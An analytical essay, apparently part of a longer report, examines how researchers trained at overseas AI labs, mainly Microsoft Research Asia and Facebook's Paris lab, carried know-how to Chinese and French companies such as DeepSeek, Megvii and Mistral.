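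Neither study covers the moves at issue in the dispute over overseas labs. Li and colleagues kept only moves between listed firms with headquarters in the same region. That excludes anyone who joins a startup, as well as a researcher who leaves Google's London lab for a British company, because Google's headquarters are in California. Wang and colleagues looked only at what American companies gained. Neither set of results would include an engineer who went from Microsoft in Beijing to ByteDance.

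### From the factory to the research lab

The factory studies assume that a worker's know-how mainly raises that worker's own output. This may be roughly true of a machinist, but in AI one person's knowledge can affect an entire project. Suppose a startup with 200 employees hires one engineer from a leading lab. By the Norwegian method, she adds the equivalent of a fifth of a worker, or 0.1 percent of the staff. If she also spots a mistake that would have ruined a $20 million training run, she saves the startup far more than her salary.

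Know-how in AI probably also goes out of date faster. According to Nilsson Hakkala and Sembenelli, the economists Stoyanov and Zubanov found that Danish firms that hired from more productive firms kept the benefit for four years, gaining 1.64 percent in total. An engineer who left an AI lab in 2022 would know little about how labs train models in 2026, although the habits of running careful experiments should stay useful longer than any particular training method.

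The evidence conflicts on whether better-educated workers transfer more know-how. Balsvik found no clear gain from them, but the Finnish gains appeared only in research-heavy industries. In Brazil, Poole found that more skilled workers were better at passing on what they had learned at multinationals, as Nilsson Hakkala and Sembenelli also report. Poole inferred this from the wages of the newcomers' colleagues, not from the firms' output. It seems more likely than not that highly trained researchers transfer at least as much know-how as factory workers do, but none of these studies measured researchers in a lab.

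Pay differs too, because Norwegian plants paid newcomers much less than they were worth, while employers of leading AI researchers bid openly and very high. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered some researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. With pay that high, a researcher may capture nearly all the value of the know-how, and the spillover to the new employer could be close to zero.

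This would matter to an economist asking whether local firms gain know-how without paying for it. It would not reassure the American critics of labs in China, because a company can use what an engineer knows just as well whether it paid full price for her or less. For their purposes, the relevant Norwegian figure is the 20 percent productivity premium rather than the 15-point gap between productivity and pay.

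### Are the best people the ones who leave?

All these estimates could mislead if the people who move differ from those who stay. If a lab's most talented researchers leave, their later success will make the lab's training look more valuable than it was.

In Norway the opposite seems to have happened. Workers who moved to local firms had earned about 3 percent less in the year before the move than similar colleagues who stayed at the multinational. Fosfuri and colleagues offer a reason in a second version of their model, in which only the multinational knows how useful a worker would be to the local firm. The multinational bids hard to keep the valuable workers and lets the others leave, so the local firm tends to get the workers who are least useful to it.

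This is less likely to happen with AI researchers. Their papers are public, so a rival can see who wrote the important ones and ask former colleagues who did the work. The rival can then bid for the best people with some confidence. Engineers who keep a computing cluster running rarely have such a public record, so a company may find it easier to keep its best engineers than its best-known scientists.

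Workers' ability may also explain part of the gain at the new employer. Abolhassani, an economist at the University of Groningen, found that the benefits of hiring from multinationals were correlated with the education and skill of the people hired. Balsvik adjusts for ability using each worker's wage history, which works only to the extent that wages reflect ability. In AI, wages may be a poor measure of ability early in a career, when a future star and an average graduate can earn the same salary.

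How much credit or blame an overseas lab deserves for a former employee's skill depends on how much of that skill came from training rather than talent, though the distinction doesn't matter to the firm that hires her. Suppose she produces 150 units of work at a local company where her colleagues produce 100. If she would have produced 130 without working at the lab, the lab added only 20 of the 50 extra units.

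## What became of the people trained at Microsoft Research Asia?

Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) is the best-documented case of an overseas lab whose researchers moved into local industry. Its alumni include senior scientists who had built their careers abroad before Microsoft hired them, and the students and new graduates they trained. The lab deserves much less credit for the senior scientists' skills.

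### Six people and $80 million

Bill Gates committed $80 million for a Beijing lab of about 100 people and hired Kai-Fu Lee, a speech recognition scientist who had worked at Apple, to run it. The lab opened in November 1998 with six staff. According to Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003), the lab was told, like the company's other labs, to explore whatever interested its researchers and might advance computing in five to ten years. The fullest history is *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* by the journalist Wang (2016), who interviewed most of the founders. Whampoa was the military academy that trained commanders for both sides of China's civil war.

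Lee needed senior scientists, and few people in China had an international reputation in computing. Before 2000, scholars there published fewer than 15 papers a year at conferences of the ACM, the field's main professional body, which was under 0.5 percent of the total. Lee therefore recruited Chinese scientists working in the United States. Many refused because they thought China had no environment for serious research. Ya-Qin Zhang, who ran a laboratory in New Jersey, accepted, and his decision helped persuade others, including Hongjiang Zhang of Hewlett-Packard. Nearly 20 such scientists had joined Microsoft's lab by its first anniversary.

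Know-how reached China before Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) trained anyone. Ya-Qin Zhang, later president of Baidu, and Hongjiang Zhang, later chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, appear on most lists of MSRA alumni, but the lab mainly gave them a reason to move to China rather than training them.

Microsoft promoted Lee to its American headquarters in 2000. Ya-Qin Zhang succeeded him, followed by Harry Shum in 2004 and Hsiao-Wuen Hon in 2007. Lidong Zhou, who had joined Microsoft in 2002, succeeded Hon and is the present head (Yicai Global, *Microsoft Research Asia Promotes Scientist Zhou Lidong to President*). By 2008 the lab had 350 full-time employees and about as many interns (Microsoft, 2008). The name now also covers sites in Vancouver, Tokyo, Hong Kong and Singapore, where the lab completed its first year in September 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore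 lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026). A recent MSRA alumnus may therefore never have worked in mainland China.

### What a junior researcher learned

Lee hired dozens of new PhDs from Chinese universities alongside the returning scientists. Shum read their theses and told Hongjiang Zhang that he felt like crying because such good students wrote so badly. Their papers took pages to reach the point and barely analysed their experimental results.

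The senior scientists taught trainees by going over their work repeatedly, sometimes taking a paper through dozens of revisions. Jirong Wen, now a dean at Renmin University, reported one-on-one to Hongjiang Zhang every week and dreaded it. Zhang once lost his temper with a student who had accepted all his corrections in Word without reading them. Zhang had reason to object, because the student would get a better paper without learning how to write the next one.

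Shum's group aimed at SIGGRAPH, the leading conference on computer graphics, which had accepted very few papers from mainland China. The group had its first paper accepted in 2000. The lab had seven accepted in 2003 and nine in 2005, about a tenth of the world total. These acceptances are better evidence of training than a list of later job titles, because some of the people who had written those weak theses were publishing at the top of their field within a few years. But Shum and other experienced scientists worked on the papers too, and Shum's wife corrected the English. The acceptances therefore measure what the team could do, which may have been more than a junior member could do after leaving it.

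Juniors also learned which problems were worth their time. Ya-Qin Zhang allowed them to publish only in the top five conferences and journals, and discouraged them from competing for Chinese prizes, because he feared they would get into the habit of writing many second-rate papers. Wen said that the managers were scientists themselves and could tell when one paper in three years was worth more than many others.

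Researchers who left the lab gave up some resources that were scarce in China, unless their new employer was equally rich. When one early member wanted eight new computers, Lee told him to buy them, while a former classmate in Hong Kong had waited half a year for a grant to buy one.

Engineering judgement is easier for people to take with them. Leiphone's *我所知道的张磊*, a Chinese feature from October 2026, describes a 2002 contest inside the lab to build face detection for Windows. Lei Zhang, who had finished his doctorate less than two years earlier and did not specialise in faces, led a small team against an established expert. Before writing any code, he tested the existing methods and found that they produced about one false face for every real one. Academic papers mostly compared how many faces a system found, but users would care much more about false alarms, such as boxes drawn around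 street lamps. He made the number of false alarms the measure of success, and his team rewrote the software. After three months, the team had cut false alarms to 1 percent and won the contest.

A reader could learn the algorithm from a paper on the winning method, but would be less likely to learn to ask, before starting, whether the field was measuring the wrong thing. The participants told this admiring story more than 20 years later, so the details may be exaggerated. But Leiphone reports that Jian Wang, who joined the lab with a doctorate in psychology and later built Alibaba's cloud business, also credited MSRA with his engineering skills.

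The lab's name was valuable too. Ming Zhou, who led its language research, told Wang that all of his interns had received job offers. That may be because they had learned so much, or because employers knew how selective the lab was.

### Why they left and where they went

For its first decade the lab lost few of its leaders to Chinese companies, but that changed as those companies grew. Hongjiang Zhang told Wang that he came to feel his work had little to do with Chinese users, who searched with Baidu instead of Microsoft's Bing and chatted on Tencent's QQ instead of Microsoft's MSN. Ya-Qin Zhang thought no multinational could have prevented this.

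The auction model of Fosfuri and colleagues fits these departures fairly well. Microsoft had little Chinese search or chat business for a former employee to damage, so it had less reason to outbid Baidu. But money was probably not the only consideration. Hongjiang Zhang recalled that when he resigned, nobody at Microsoft tried very hard to persuade him to stay, because they knew it would not work.

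Jian Wang left for Alibaba in 2008 and began developing Alibaba Cloud the following year. He traced the idea partly to an MSRA department that received more data from Microsoft's users than it could keep, which convinced him early on that data would matter. According to MacroPolo's *The Chinese Talent Behind Your Favorite Generative AI Product* (2023), Jingdong Wang became chief scientist at Baidu after 14 years at MSRA, and Wei-Ying Ma became a vice president of ByteDance's AI Lab after 15. Both are much stronger examples of training than Ya-Qin Zhang, because they spent most of their early careers at MSRA.

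Several people trained at the lab later founded companies. Long Zhu, a member of Lei Zhang's face detection team, founded Yitu, one of China's largest facial recognition companies. Changhu Wang moved from Microsoft to ByteDance's AI Lab and then started a video generation company that Leiphone values at more than $2 billion. Leiphone also counts Colin Huang, the founder of the discount shopping company Pinduoduo, who worked under Lei Zhang as a final-year undergraduate. Huang then took a master's degree in the United States and worked at Google before returning to China. His internship at the lab was in image search and probably had little to do with Pinduoduo's success.

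After leaving Microsoft and then Google, Lee founded Sinovation Ventures, which invests in startups. The lab's alumni association lists Shum as chairman of a digital economy institute in Shenzhen, Hongjiang Zhang as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Ya-Qin Zhang as dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (Microsoft Research, *微软亚洲研究院院友会*, 2024). The Washington Times (2025) reports that BAAI's director, Zhongyuan Wang, is also a former MSRA researcher.

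Engineers get less attention than scientists. Around 2013, at the annual meeting of the phone maker Xiaomi, Hongjiang Zhang asked who had come from Microsoft's Advanced Technology Center, a product development group that had grown out of MSRA. Forty-three people raised their hands. Few of them would appear in a list of famous alumni, and a count limited to the research lab would omit them too. But 43 engineers who have shipped software together may help a young company more than one famous scientist would.

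The alumni have also kept in touch through an association founded in 2016. It holds an annual conference, online talks and meetings for entrepreneurs, and has branches in Seattle, Silicon Valley and several Chinese cities. Eric Chang, a senior director at the lab, told Microsoft's news site that this close network was one of the lab's greatest contributions to Chinese research and development.

### How many alumni are there?

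The most complete figure comes from Microsoft Research's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, written for the lab's 20th anniversary in 2018, which puts the number of alumni at about 7,000 worldwide. It does not explain the count, but the alumni association includes former employees, interns and visiting scholars, so the figure probably covers all of them. MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China's economy, gave a figure of more than 5,000 in 2023, which is consistent with 7,000 but less informative.

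Most of these people were interns. The lab had employed 2,500 student interns by 2008, according to Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia*, and Wang puts the number of Chinese interns at more than 4,800 by 2016. If the total kept growing at that rate, close to 300 a year, it would have reached about 5,400 by 2018, or roughly three quarters of the 7,000 alumni.

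Wang also reports that in 2016 more than 500 of them worked at large Chinese technology companies, such as Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Lenovo, and more than 100 taught at leading Chinese universities and research institutes. If all of these people had been interns, they would make up about one in eight of the 4,800. The rest may have joined startups or smaller firms, gone abroad, still been studying or left the field, but nobody has published a breakdown.

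Baining Guo, one of the lab's senior scientists, repeats a saying that over half of China's technology leaders came from MSRA. The saying is about the top of an industry, where a few dozen people are enough to make it sound plausible. The typical alumnus was a student who spent some time in the lab and then took a job that no journalist has written about. An estimate of the lab's average effect has to include those people too. If 50 former interns each made a large difference and the other 4,750 made none, the average effect would be small, though the total could still be large.

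### The four authors of ResNet

The lab's best-known research is the 2015 paper *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, usually shortened to ResNet. Matt Sheehan traced its authors' careers in MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019).

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. Researchers found that beyond a certain depth, adding layers made a network worse, even on the images used to train it, although more layers should allow it to recognise more complicated patterns. The extra layers would have done no harm if they had passed their input along unchanged, but training did not reliably find that solution.

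ResNet added shortcuts to a neural network. Each shortcut carries the input of a small block of layers, *x*, around the block and adds it to what the block computes, *F(x)*, so that the output is *F(x) + x*. The block only has to learn a change to its input. If no change is useful, training can push *F(x)* towards zero and the input passes through intact. This made it possible to train a network with 152 layers, when leading networks a year earlier had about 20. It won two major image recognition contests in 2015. DeepMind used the technique in AlphaGo Zero, its champion Go program, and today's large language models use the same kind of shortcut. Sheehan found that ResNet was the most cited paper in any academic field between 2014 and mid-2019.

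All four authors had taken their degrees at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none appeared to have lived or worked outside China before the paper. All of them later left Microsoft:

- **Kaiming He**, the lead author, joined Facebook's AI lab in California in 2016. He became a professor at MIT in 2024 and took a part-time post at Google DeepMind the next year.
- **Jian Sun** joined Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, and became its chief scientist. He died in 2022.
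- **Xiangyu Zhang** also joined Megvii. He later became chief scientist of StepFun, a Shanghai company that develops large AI models.
- **Shaoqing Ren** co-founded Momenta, a Beijing self-driving company, with two other MSRA alumni. He left in 2020 for the Chinese electric carmaker NIO, where he led work on automated driving.

Megvii is the reason American critics cite this case. In October 2019 the US government put the company on its entity list because of its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. American exporters must obtain a licence before supplying a listed firm. Sun and Zhang were already working at Megvii by then, and the listing could not remove the knowledge they had gained at MSRA. According to The Dispatch, Megvii also trained its facial recognition software on a public Microsoft database, which it could have done without hiring anyone.

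Megvii also did not need to hire anyone to use ResNet. The team put the paper online as soon as it had won the main contest, and Sheehan notes that other researchers found the method fairly easy to reproduce. Megvii gained two people who might make the next advance. In 2017 they and two colleagues published ShuffleNet, an image recognition network efficient enough to run on a phone. I think ShuffleNet is better evidence of transferred capability than ResNet, because it shows them doing frontier research for their new employer.

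The case is weak evidence of where alumni usually go. Three of the four authors stayed in China, but Sheehan chose the paper because it was so successful, and they are only four of several thousand alumni. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share staying in China could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

The ResNet case also can't separate the effect of the researchers' training from that of their talent. Kaiming He and Jian Sun had worked together since about 2009, six years before ResNet, but the case includes no equally able researchers who went elsewhere to compare them with.

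### DeepSeek and its competitors

DeepSeek is a more recent case, and its papers list its researchers by name. Asia Times searched public records for the people who worked on R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, and found that several had links to MSRA. Yu Wu was an intern there from 2013 to 2019 and then joined the staff. Daya Guo had mentors at the lab from 2017 to 2023. College Towns, which collected the contributors' public biographies, lists his doctorate as a joint programme between MSRA and Sun Yat-sen University. Zhenda Xie was an intern at the lab from 2018 to 2023.

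Two more, Zhihong Shao and Zhibin Gou, wrote papers with an MSRA researcher. LabIndex, an unsigned online directory, lists both as former interns who worked on ToRA, a project that taught language models to solve mathematics problems using software tools. The Asia Times article is seriously wrong about which models DeepSeek derived from which, but the other two sources support its account of Guo, Shao and Gou.

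That makes at least five people, one of whom had been an employee. Telecomlive's *Microsoft responds to DeepSeek hiring employees from the company’s ‘controversial lab’* reports that the New York Post had earlier found at least four, using GitHub and LinkedIn profiles. Both counts are minimums, because a researcher with no public profile would not show up.

The five MSRA alumni make up about 2 percent of the 223 authors that Zegart and Johnston (2025) counted across DeepSeek's first five papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. But many of the 223 had minor roles, and some annotated data or worked on the business side. Zegart and Johnston found that R1 had 18 "core contributors", and four of the five alumni were among them. Guo and Shao were also two of the four core contributors to DeepSeek's 2024 coding model.

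Their earlier research was also relevant to R1. Guo had studied AI models of computer code during his doctorate, and Shao and Gou had worked on mathematical reasoning, one of R1's main strengths. Three of the five had spent at least five years at MSRA, so "intern" here can mean close to a full research apprenticeship. This supports the critics' claim that the lab helped train some of DeepSeek's most important researchers. It doesn't show that DeepSeek would have failed without them, since most of the core contributors have no known link to the lab.

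Zegart and Johnston stress that 111 of the 201 authors whose affiliations they could trace had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. They interpret this as evidence that China can now train such people by itself. But a researcher can spend years at Microsoft Research Asia without leaving Beijing, so a career entirely in China may still include training by an American company.

Their database is also a poor guide to how many DeepSeek authors passed through MSRA, because it gets some of the relevant careers wrong. It places Guo at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom, probably through a mix-up with the Beijing lab. It lists Xie for eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American optics society, although Asia Times has him at Tsinghua and MSRA for most of the relevant period. He probably shares a name with an optics researcher.

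Other Chinese developers vary widely in their ties to MSRA. Daxin Jiang staffed StepFun with former MSRA colleagues, according to KrASIA. With Xiangyu Zhang as chief scientist, StepFun is probably the current developer that owes most to the lab. Asia Times describes Jingren Zhou, who ran Alibaba's research academy, as a former Microsoft partner with a doctorate from Columbia, but does not connect him with MSRA. The Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* (2026) credits a university lab with nurturing Jie Tang, who later helped found Zhipu, and his former student Zhilin Yang, who later helped found Moonshot AI.

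Chinese universities that train AI researchers can also have links to Microsoft. Marina Zhang, a scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, said in Times Higher Education's article *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* that DeepSeek's core team was almost entirely a product of Chinese higher education. One of her examples was Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, whose dean, Ya-Qin Zhang, was the second head of MSRA.

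## What do the labs' ties with universities pass on?

Most of the people who trained at MSRA were students whose universities continued to teach them and award their degrees. The lab worked with them through internships, fellowships, joint doctorates and labs it shared with universities, and some of its staff later became professors. These ties differ mostly in how long a student works beside an experienced researcher, which matters because people usually pick up tacit knowledge by working together.

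### Internships and fellowships

Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) has offered more than 400 internships a year to students from over 300 universities in more than 20 countries, according to its *"Stars of Tomorrow" Internship Program*. Interns work on the lab's research and also get training in programming, product development and business writing. Since 2021, MSRA's separate *StarLeap Program* has given interns joint supervisors from several of the lab's sites.

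The figure of 400 is hard to reconcile with Wang's count of Chinese interns, which implies fewer than 300 a year. Students from other countries would account for part of the gap. Microsoft may also have applied a recent figure to the programme's whole history.

Xiaofei He, an intern under Hongjiang Zhang and later a professor at Zhejiang University, told Wang that research was like the work of the skilled butcher in a Chinese fable, who plans where to make the first cut. Readers of a published paper see the approach that worked, while an intern can also hear the group argue about other approaches and try one that fails. How much an intern learns this way depends on the length of the stay, and long stays seem to have been rare. MSRA's language researchers trained more than 500 interns in two decades but only 20 PhDs and 20 postdocs, according to Synced (2019).

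Microsoft's fellowship is for doctoral students at universities in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. By 2022, Microsoft had given it to 452 people (Microsoft Research, 2016, page since updated). Each 2022 fellow was to receive $10,000. Fellows were also offered a senior researcher as a personal mentor until graduation and the chance of an internship, which were probably more valuable than the money.

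Microsoft treats fellowship money as a gift and places no restrictions on a fellow's intellectual property unless the fellow also becomes an intern. That exception is sensible, since interns see unpublished work. But such terms cover only inventions and documents, so they can't stop former interns from using the better judgement they gained about which experiments to run.

### Joint doctorates

Students in MSRA's joint doctoral programme with Southeast University in Nanjing spend three to four years of the doctorate at the lab, according to a 2022 Microsoft Research brochure. Supervisors from both institutions choose them in the third year of their first degree, looking for mathematical ability, good programming and a love of research more than high marks. The students spend their fourth undergraduate year at MSRA, where they write their thesis under a Microsoft researcher. They then return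 to the university for a year of doctoral courses before starting research with a supervisor from each institution.

A graduate of this programme may therefore have worked in the lab for four or five years, long enough to see several projects fail. The university gets a doctoral graduate whom Microsoft helped train, and its professor probably also learns something from supervising alongside an industrial researcher. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology agreed to a similar scheme in 2005, in which students would spend their first year at the university and do their research in Beijing (edu.cn's *HKUST, Microsoft to launch PhD joint scheme on computer science*).

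The programme is small. Microsoft Research counted more than 150 Chinese students between 1998 and 2013, and the 2022 brochure gives a total of over 200, from 14 Chinese universities. Taken at face value, these numbers mean the intake fell from about ten a year to about six. Two hundred is about 3 percent of the 7,000 alumni Microsoft counted in 2018.

The joint doctorates may matter much more than that percentage suggests. Daya Guo, one of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, took a joint doctorate with MSRA. The brochure also profiles Yu Wu, a joint doctoral student from Beihang University then in a third year at Microsoft, who appears to be the Yu Wu who worked on R1. If so, at least two of the five known MSRA alumni on that project came through this programme. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the programme picks exceptional students to begin with. Still, critics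 who want to know where the lab passed on the most skill should probably look at this programme before the thousands of interns.

### Shared labs and professors

In 2006 MSRA began running joint labs at leading Chinese universities. *Microsoft Research* (2013), a blog's copy of the company's description, reports more than 200 completed projects, 1,000 papers and 1,000 students in about six years. The students could take part without leaving their university, so most probably spent less time with Microsoft's researchers than an intern did. But a joint project also involves the professor, who will still be teaching after the students have left.

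Microsoft gets recruits in return. Many graduates of the universities it works with end up at MSRA, according to Microsoft.

Alumni who become professors could reach the most people in the long run. If each of the roughly 100 Wang counted took on two doctoral students a year for 20 years, they would train about 4,000 researchers, twenty times as many as the joint doctorate had enrolled by 2022. But these students would learn a weaker and older version of what their professors learned, and universities seldom have a company's computers or data.

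The lab also took people from universities, so we shouldn't credit it with everything these professors know. Wang reports that many of its early researchers had given up secure teaching posts to join. Ming Zhou, for example, had taught at Tsinghua for eight years. When such a researcher returns to teaching, the university gains whatever they learned at Microsoft but had to do without them in the meantime.

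Some alumni also pass on knowledge of how to run a lab. In 2016 Xiaofei He, who had become head of research at the ride-hailing company Didi while remaining a professor, visited Kai-Fu Lee to ask how Lee had set up MSRA.

Microsoft's recent retreat from China may be sending more of its people into universities. The company has tried to move leading engineers abroad, but many refused and joined Chinese universities and technology firms instead, according to China Money Network's *Microsoft’s Strategic Moves in China Amid Geopolitical Tensions* (2026). The student programmes appear to have survived at least until December 2025, when the Chinese website of Microsoft Research Asia still listed internships, joint doctorates and the fellowship.

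### Where the fellows went

MacroPolo's *The Talent* has the best available figure on where these students ended up. It tracked the winners of MSRA fellowships in 2009 and 2010 and found that nearly half of those doing doctorates at Chinese universities later worked overseas.

Defenders of the lab can say that it found talented students who had stayed in China for their doctorates, and many of them later took their skills abroad. Microsoft's mentoring may have helped them do so, since a reference from a well-known researcher helps anyone applying for a job in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that in studies of the top AI papers, researchers originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as researchers from the United States did.

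Critics can answer that more than half of the fellows apparently never worked abroad. MacroPolo adds that past fellows have built leading Chinese AI startups and led research at China's largest technology companies. The "worked overseas" group could also include someone who spent two years at Google and then went home, and that person might bring China more know-how than a fellow who never left.

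Neither side can settle the matter with this figure, because nobody has published the same figure for equally good students who did not win a fellowship. If only 20 percent of those students went abroad, the fellowship probably drew people out of China. If 60 percent did, the fellowship may have helped keep people in China, perhaps by giving them a good employer in Beijing.

The group is also small. MacroPolo does not give its size, but Microsoft Research Asia's 2010 call for applications mentions just over 250 awards across the region from 1999 to 2009, or about 23 a year. Two years of awards would go to about 45 people, some of them at universities outside mainland China, so "nearly half" may mean 20 people or fewer. These fellows also finished their doctorates when China had few companies doing serious AI research, so later fellows had better reasons to stay.

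### Papers with a military university

*Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on artificial intelligence* (Financial Times, April 2019) reported that MSRA researchers had written three papers in 2018 with people from China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, controls the university. In AFP's *Microsoft's work with Chinese military university raises eyebrows* (2019), Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, said that the methods in the papers "could very well be contributing to China's crackdown on minorities in Xinjiang" and could also help to modernise the Chinese military.

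AFP does not name the papers, but three public ones from 2018 fit the descriptions. Two are about machine reading, in which a computer answers questions about a passage of text. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) deals with questions that the passage does not answer. Its system picks the most likely answer, then checks whether the sentence it came from supports it. *Attention-Guided Answer Distillation for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2018) describes training a single model to imitate a group of 12. The single model ran 12 times faster than the group and was almost as accurate.

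The third paper attracted more suspicion. The Financial Times described it as a way to recreate maps of a person's surroundings from their face, which experts thought had clear uses in surveillance. *Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives its purpose as augmented reality, such as adding a virtual hat to a selfie with realistic shading. The system finds the shiny spots on a face and uses them to calculate where the light came from. In computer graphics, an "environment map" is a record of the light arriving from each direction, which is less like spying than the term suggests.

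The method does not identify anyone, so it doesn't fit Legarda's specific worry about facial recognition, but it can reveal something about a room. From a photograph of three people, Yi and colleagues located two lamps to within about half a metre.

MSRA researchers wrote papers with people from NUDT, a military university. The three papers list both institutions, and six authors across them give NUDT as an affiliation.

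The evidence that the work passed on skill is much stronger for the two machine-reading papers than for the face paper. According to a note in both machine-reading papers, Minghao Hu, the lead author from NUDT, did the work as an intern at Microsoft. Hu was already experienced, since both papers build on a reading system that Hu had published earlier. But people acquire tacit knowledge by working with leading researchers, as Hu did at Microsoft, and it would be surprising if Hu had learned nothing. The face paper mentions no internship, and only one of its four authors worked for Microsoft. Its two NUDT authors were also at Simon Fraser University in Canada, and may well have learned more there than from Microsoft.

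No public evidence shows that the skill served a military purpose. Legarda said only that it "could", and the news reports describe no weapon, surveillance system or military project that used the work. Yu Zhou, a professor at Vassar College who studies Chinese technology, told AFP that MSRA tends to do long-term research with no immediate application. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out military use, because an army has no reason to announce it. A researcher at a military university is also more likely than most to work for the military later, and software that reads large amounts of text would be useful to any intelligence service.

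Microsoft answered that its researchers do fundamental research with leading scholars around the world, that the work complied with American and local law, and that it publishes the results for everyone's benefit. Andy Chun, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, similarly said that the papers show the whole world how to reproduce the methods. Publication is a good answer to the charge that Microsoft gave the Chinese military a secret technique, but it doesn't address the concern about training. Anyone could read Hu's papers, but very few people could spend months in the lab that produced them. Microsoft has since banned work with such universities.

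### Where governments pay for the same thing

Other countries encourage companies to train their students. France's national Cifre scheme subsidises companies to employ doctoral students whom a university lab also supervises. In Canada, the publicly supported organisation Mitacs helps pay for graduate students' research placements in companies. In Singapore, the National University of Singapore and MSRA have agreed to supervise doctoral students together for five years under a government-supported industrial doctorate programme, according to FutureCIO's *NUS and Microsoft Research Asia partner to advance AI research*.

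American universities also have joint AI labs with companies. Heston and Zwetsloot found two at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone, one with IBM and one with Microsoft.

These governments hope that students will learn what the company knows and use it locally, which is what critics fear will happen in Beijing. In France, two of the founders of Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, did their doctoral research at Facebook's Paris lab. Canada helped pay for the disputed face paper through a grant from its national science funding agency. The training is much the same in each country, so an objection to it in China has to rest on what the students and their employers may do with it.

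## Did labs in other countries seed local rivals in the same way?

Mistral, a French developer whose founders came from Facebook and DeepMind, is the clearest case outside China of lab alumni building a local rival. London and Toronto have similar companies, though both cities had leading AI researchers before Google arrived. The reverse happened in California, where the Chinese search company Baidu ran a lab whose alumni went on to build American companies.

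### Facebook's Paris lab

Facebook, now Meta, opened its Paris lab in June 2015 with six researchers and planned to have 12 by the end of the year. Facebook (2015) announced that they would do long-term research on images, language and speech. Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research, chose Paris because so many AI researchers already worked there, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook opens AI research lab in Paris, first outside US* (2015). LeCun also expected the lab to benefit local companies, the same effect that critics of Microsoft's Beijing lab object to. He told UPI (2015) that the Paris lab would "create an ecosystem around Facebook, where startups will work on similar topics".

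Facebook's lab relied heavily on doctoral students. The company signed an agreement with Inria, France's national institute for computing research, that allowed joint study (City AM's *Facebook AI research* quotes the announcement). Many students came through the state's Cifre scheme and spent three years in the lab.

*Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a Meta-funded study by the consultancy Asterès, traced 123 people who had worked or studied at the lab. Of these, 64 (52 percent) had joined as doctoral students. At MSRA, joint doctoral students made up about 3 percent of alumni. The Paris lab trained far fewer people than MSRA but gave a much larger share of them a long apprenticeship.

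Of the 42 students who had finished their doctorates, 26 had left Meta, compared with only nine of the 59 people who joined as researchers or engineers. A doctoral contract ends after three years, so graduates leave unless Meta makes them an offer, whereas staff usually have to decide to leave. Nine departures in ten years still seems very few. Asterès used LinkedIn and checked its list with current members of the lab, who may have forgotten colleagues who left early, so the list may be missing some departures.

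Nine of the leavers were at Mistral, six at Google DeepMind's Paris office and three at Kyutai, a non-profit AI lab in Paris. About half had gone to AI startups and a quarter to Google, Apple or Microsoft, but percentages are approximate because the study variously gives the number of leavers as 31, 32 and 35. Among leavers, 90 percent were in France. The study's summary reports that 93 percent of leavers remain in Paris, but according to the detailed results, that figure is for France as a whole and covers everyone except current students, including people still at Meta. By comparison, nearly half of the MSRA fellows whom MacroPolo traced from Chinese universities had worked abroad at some point, though that includes people who no longer do.

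### The founding of Mistral

Mistral's founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, met as students in the Paris area. Lample and Lacroix worked at Meta from 2014 to 2023, first as interns and then as doctoral students and researchers, according to Contrary Research. Mensch did a doctorate in machine learning and brain imaging, spent two years on postdoctoral research in mathematics, and then worked on language models at DeepMind for two and a half years. Lample and Lacroix were at Meta's Paris lab, and DeepMind had opened an office in the city in 2018, so the founders could learn from American companies without emigrating. McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn* is misleading when it introduces the three as having worked in Silicon Valley before returning to France.

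At DeepMind, Mensch worked on the 2022 study that produced the Chinchilla model. The study examined how best to use a fixed amount of computing, which can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The team found that developers had been making their models too large. A model did best with about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion and used about the same amount of computing.

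Lample and Lacroix helped write *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced Meta's first widely used family of language models. They focused on a different cost, the computing that a model's owner pays for every time someone asks it a question. Small models are cheaper to run, so the LLaMA team trained small models on much more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. The rule calls for about 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, but LLaMA's smallest model, which is that size, was trained on a trillion. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) recounts that the version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests.

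The three founded Mistral in April 2023, two months after LLaMA appeared. By October they had published a 7-billion-parameter model that beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's newer Llama 2 on every test reported in *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023). At least four of that paper's 18 authors had also co-written the LLaMA paper: Lample, Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril. Lachaux and Lavril also co-wrote *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper Meta had published about its newer model three months earlier.

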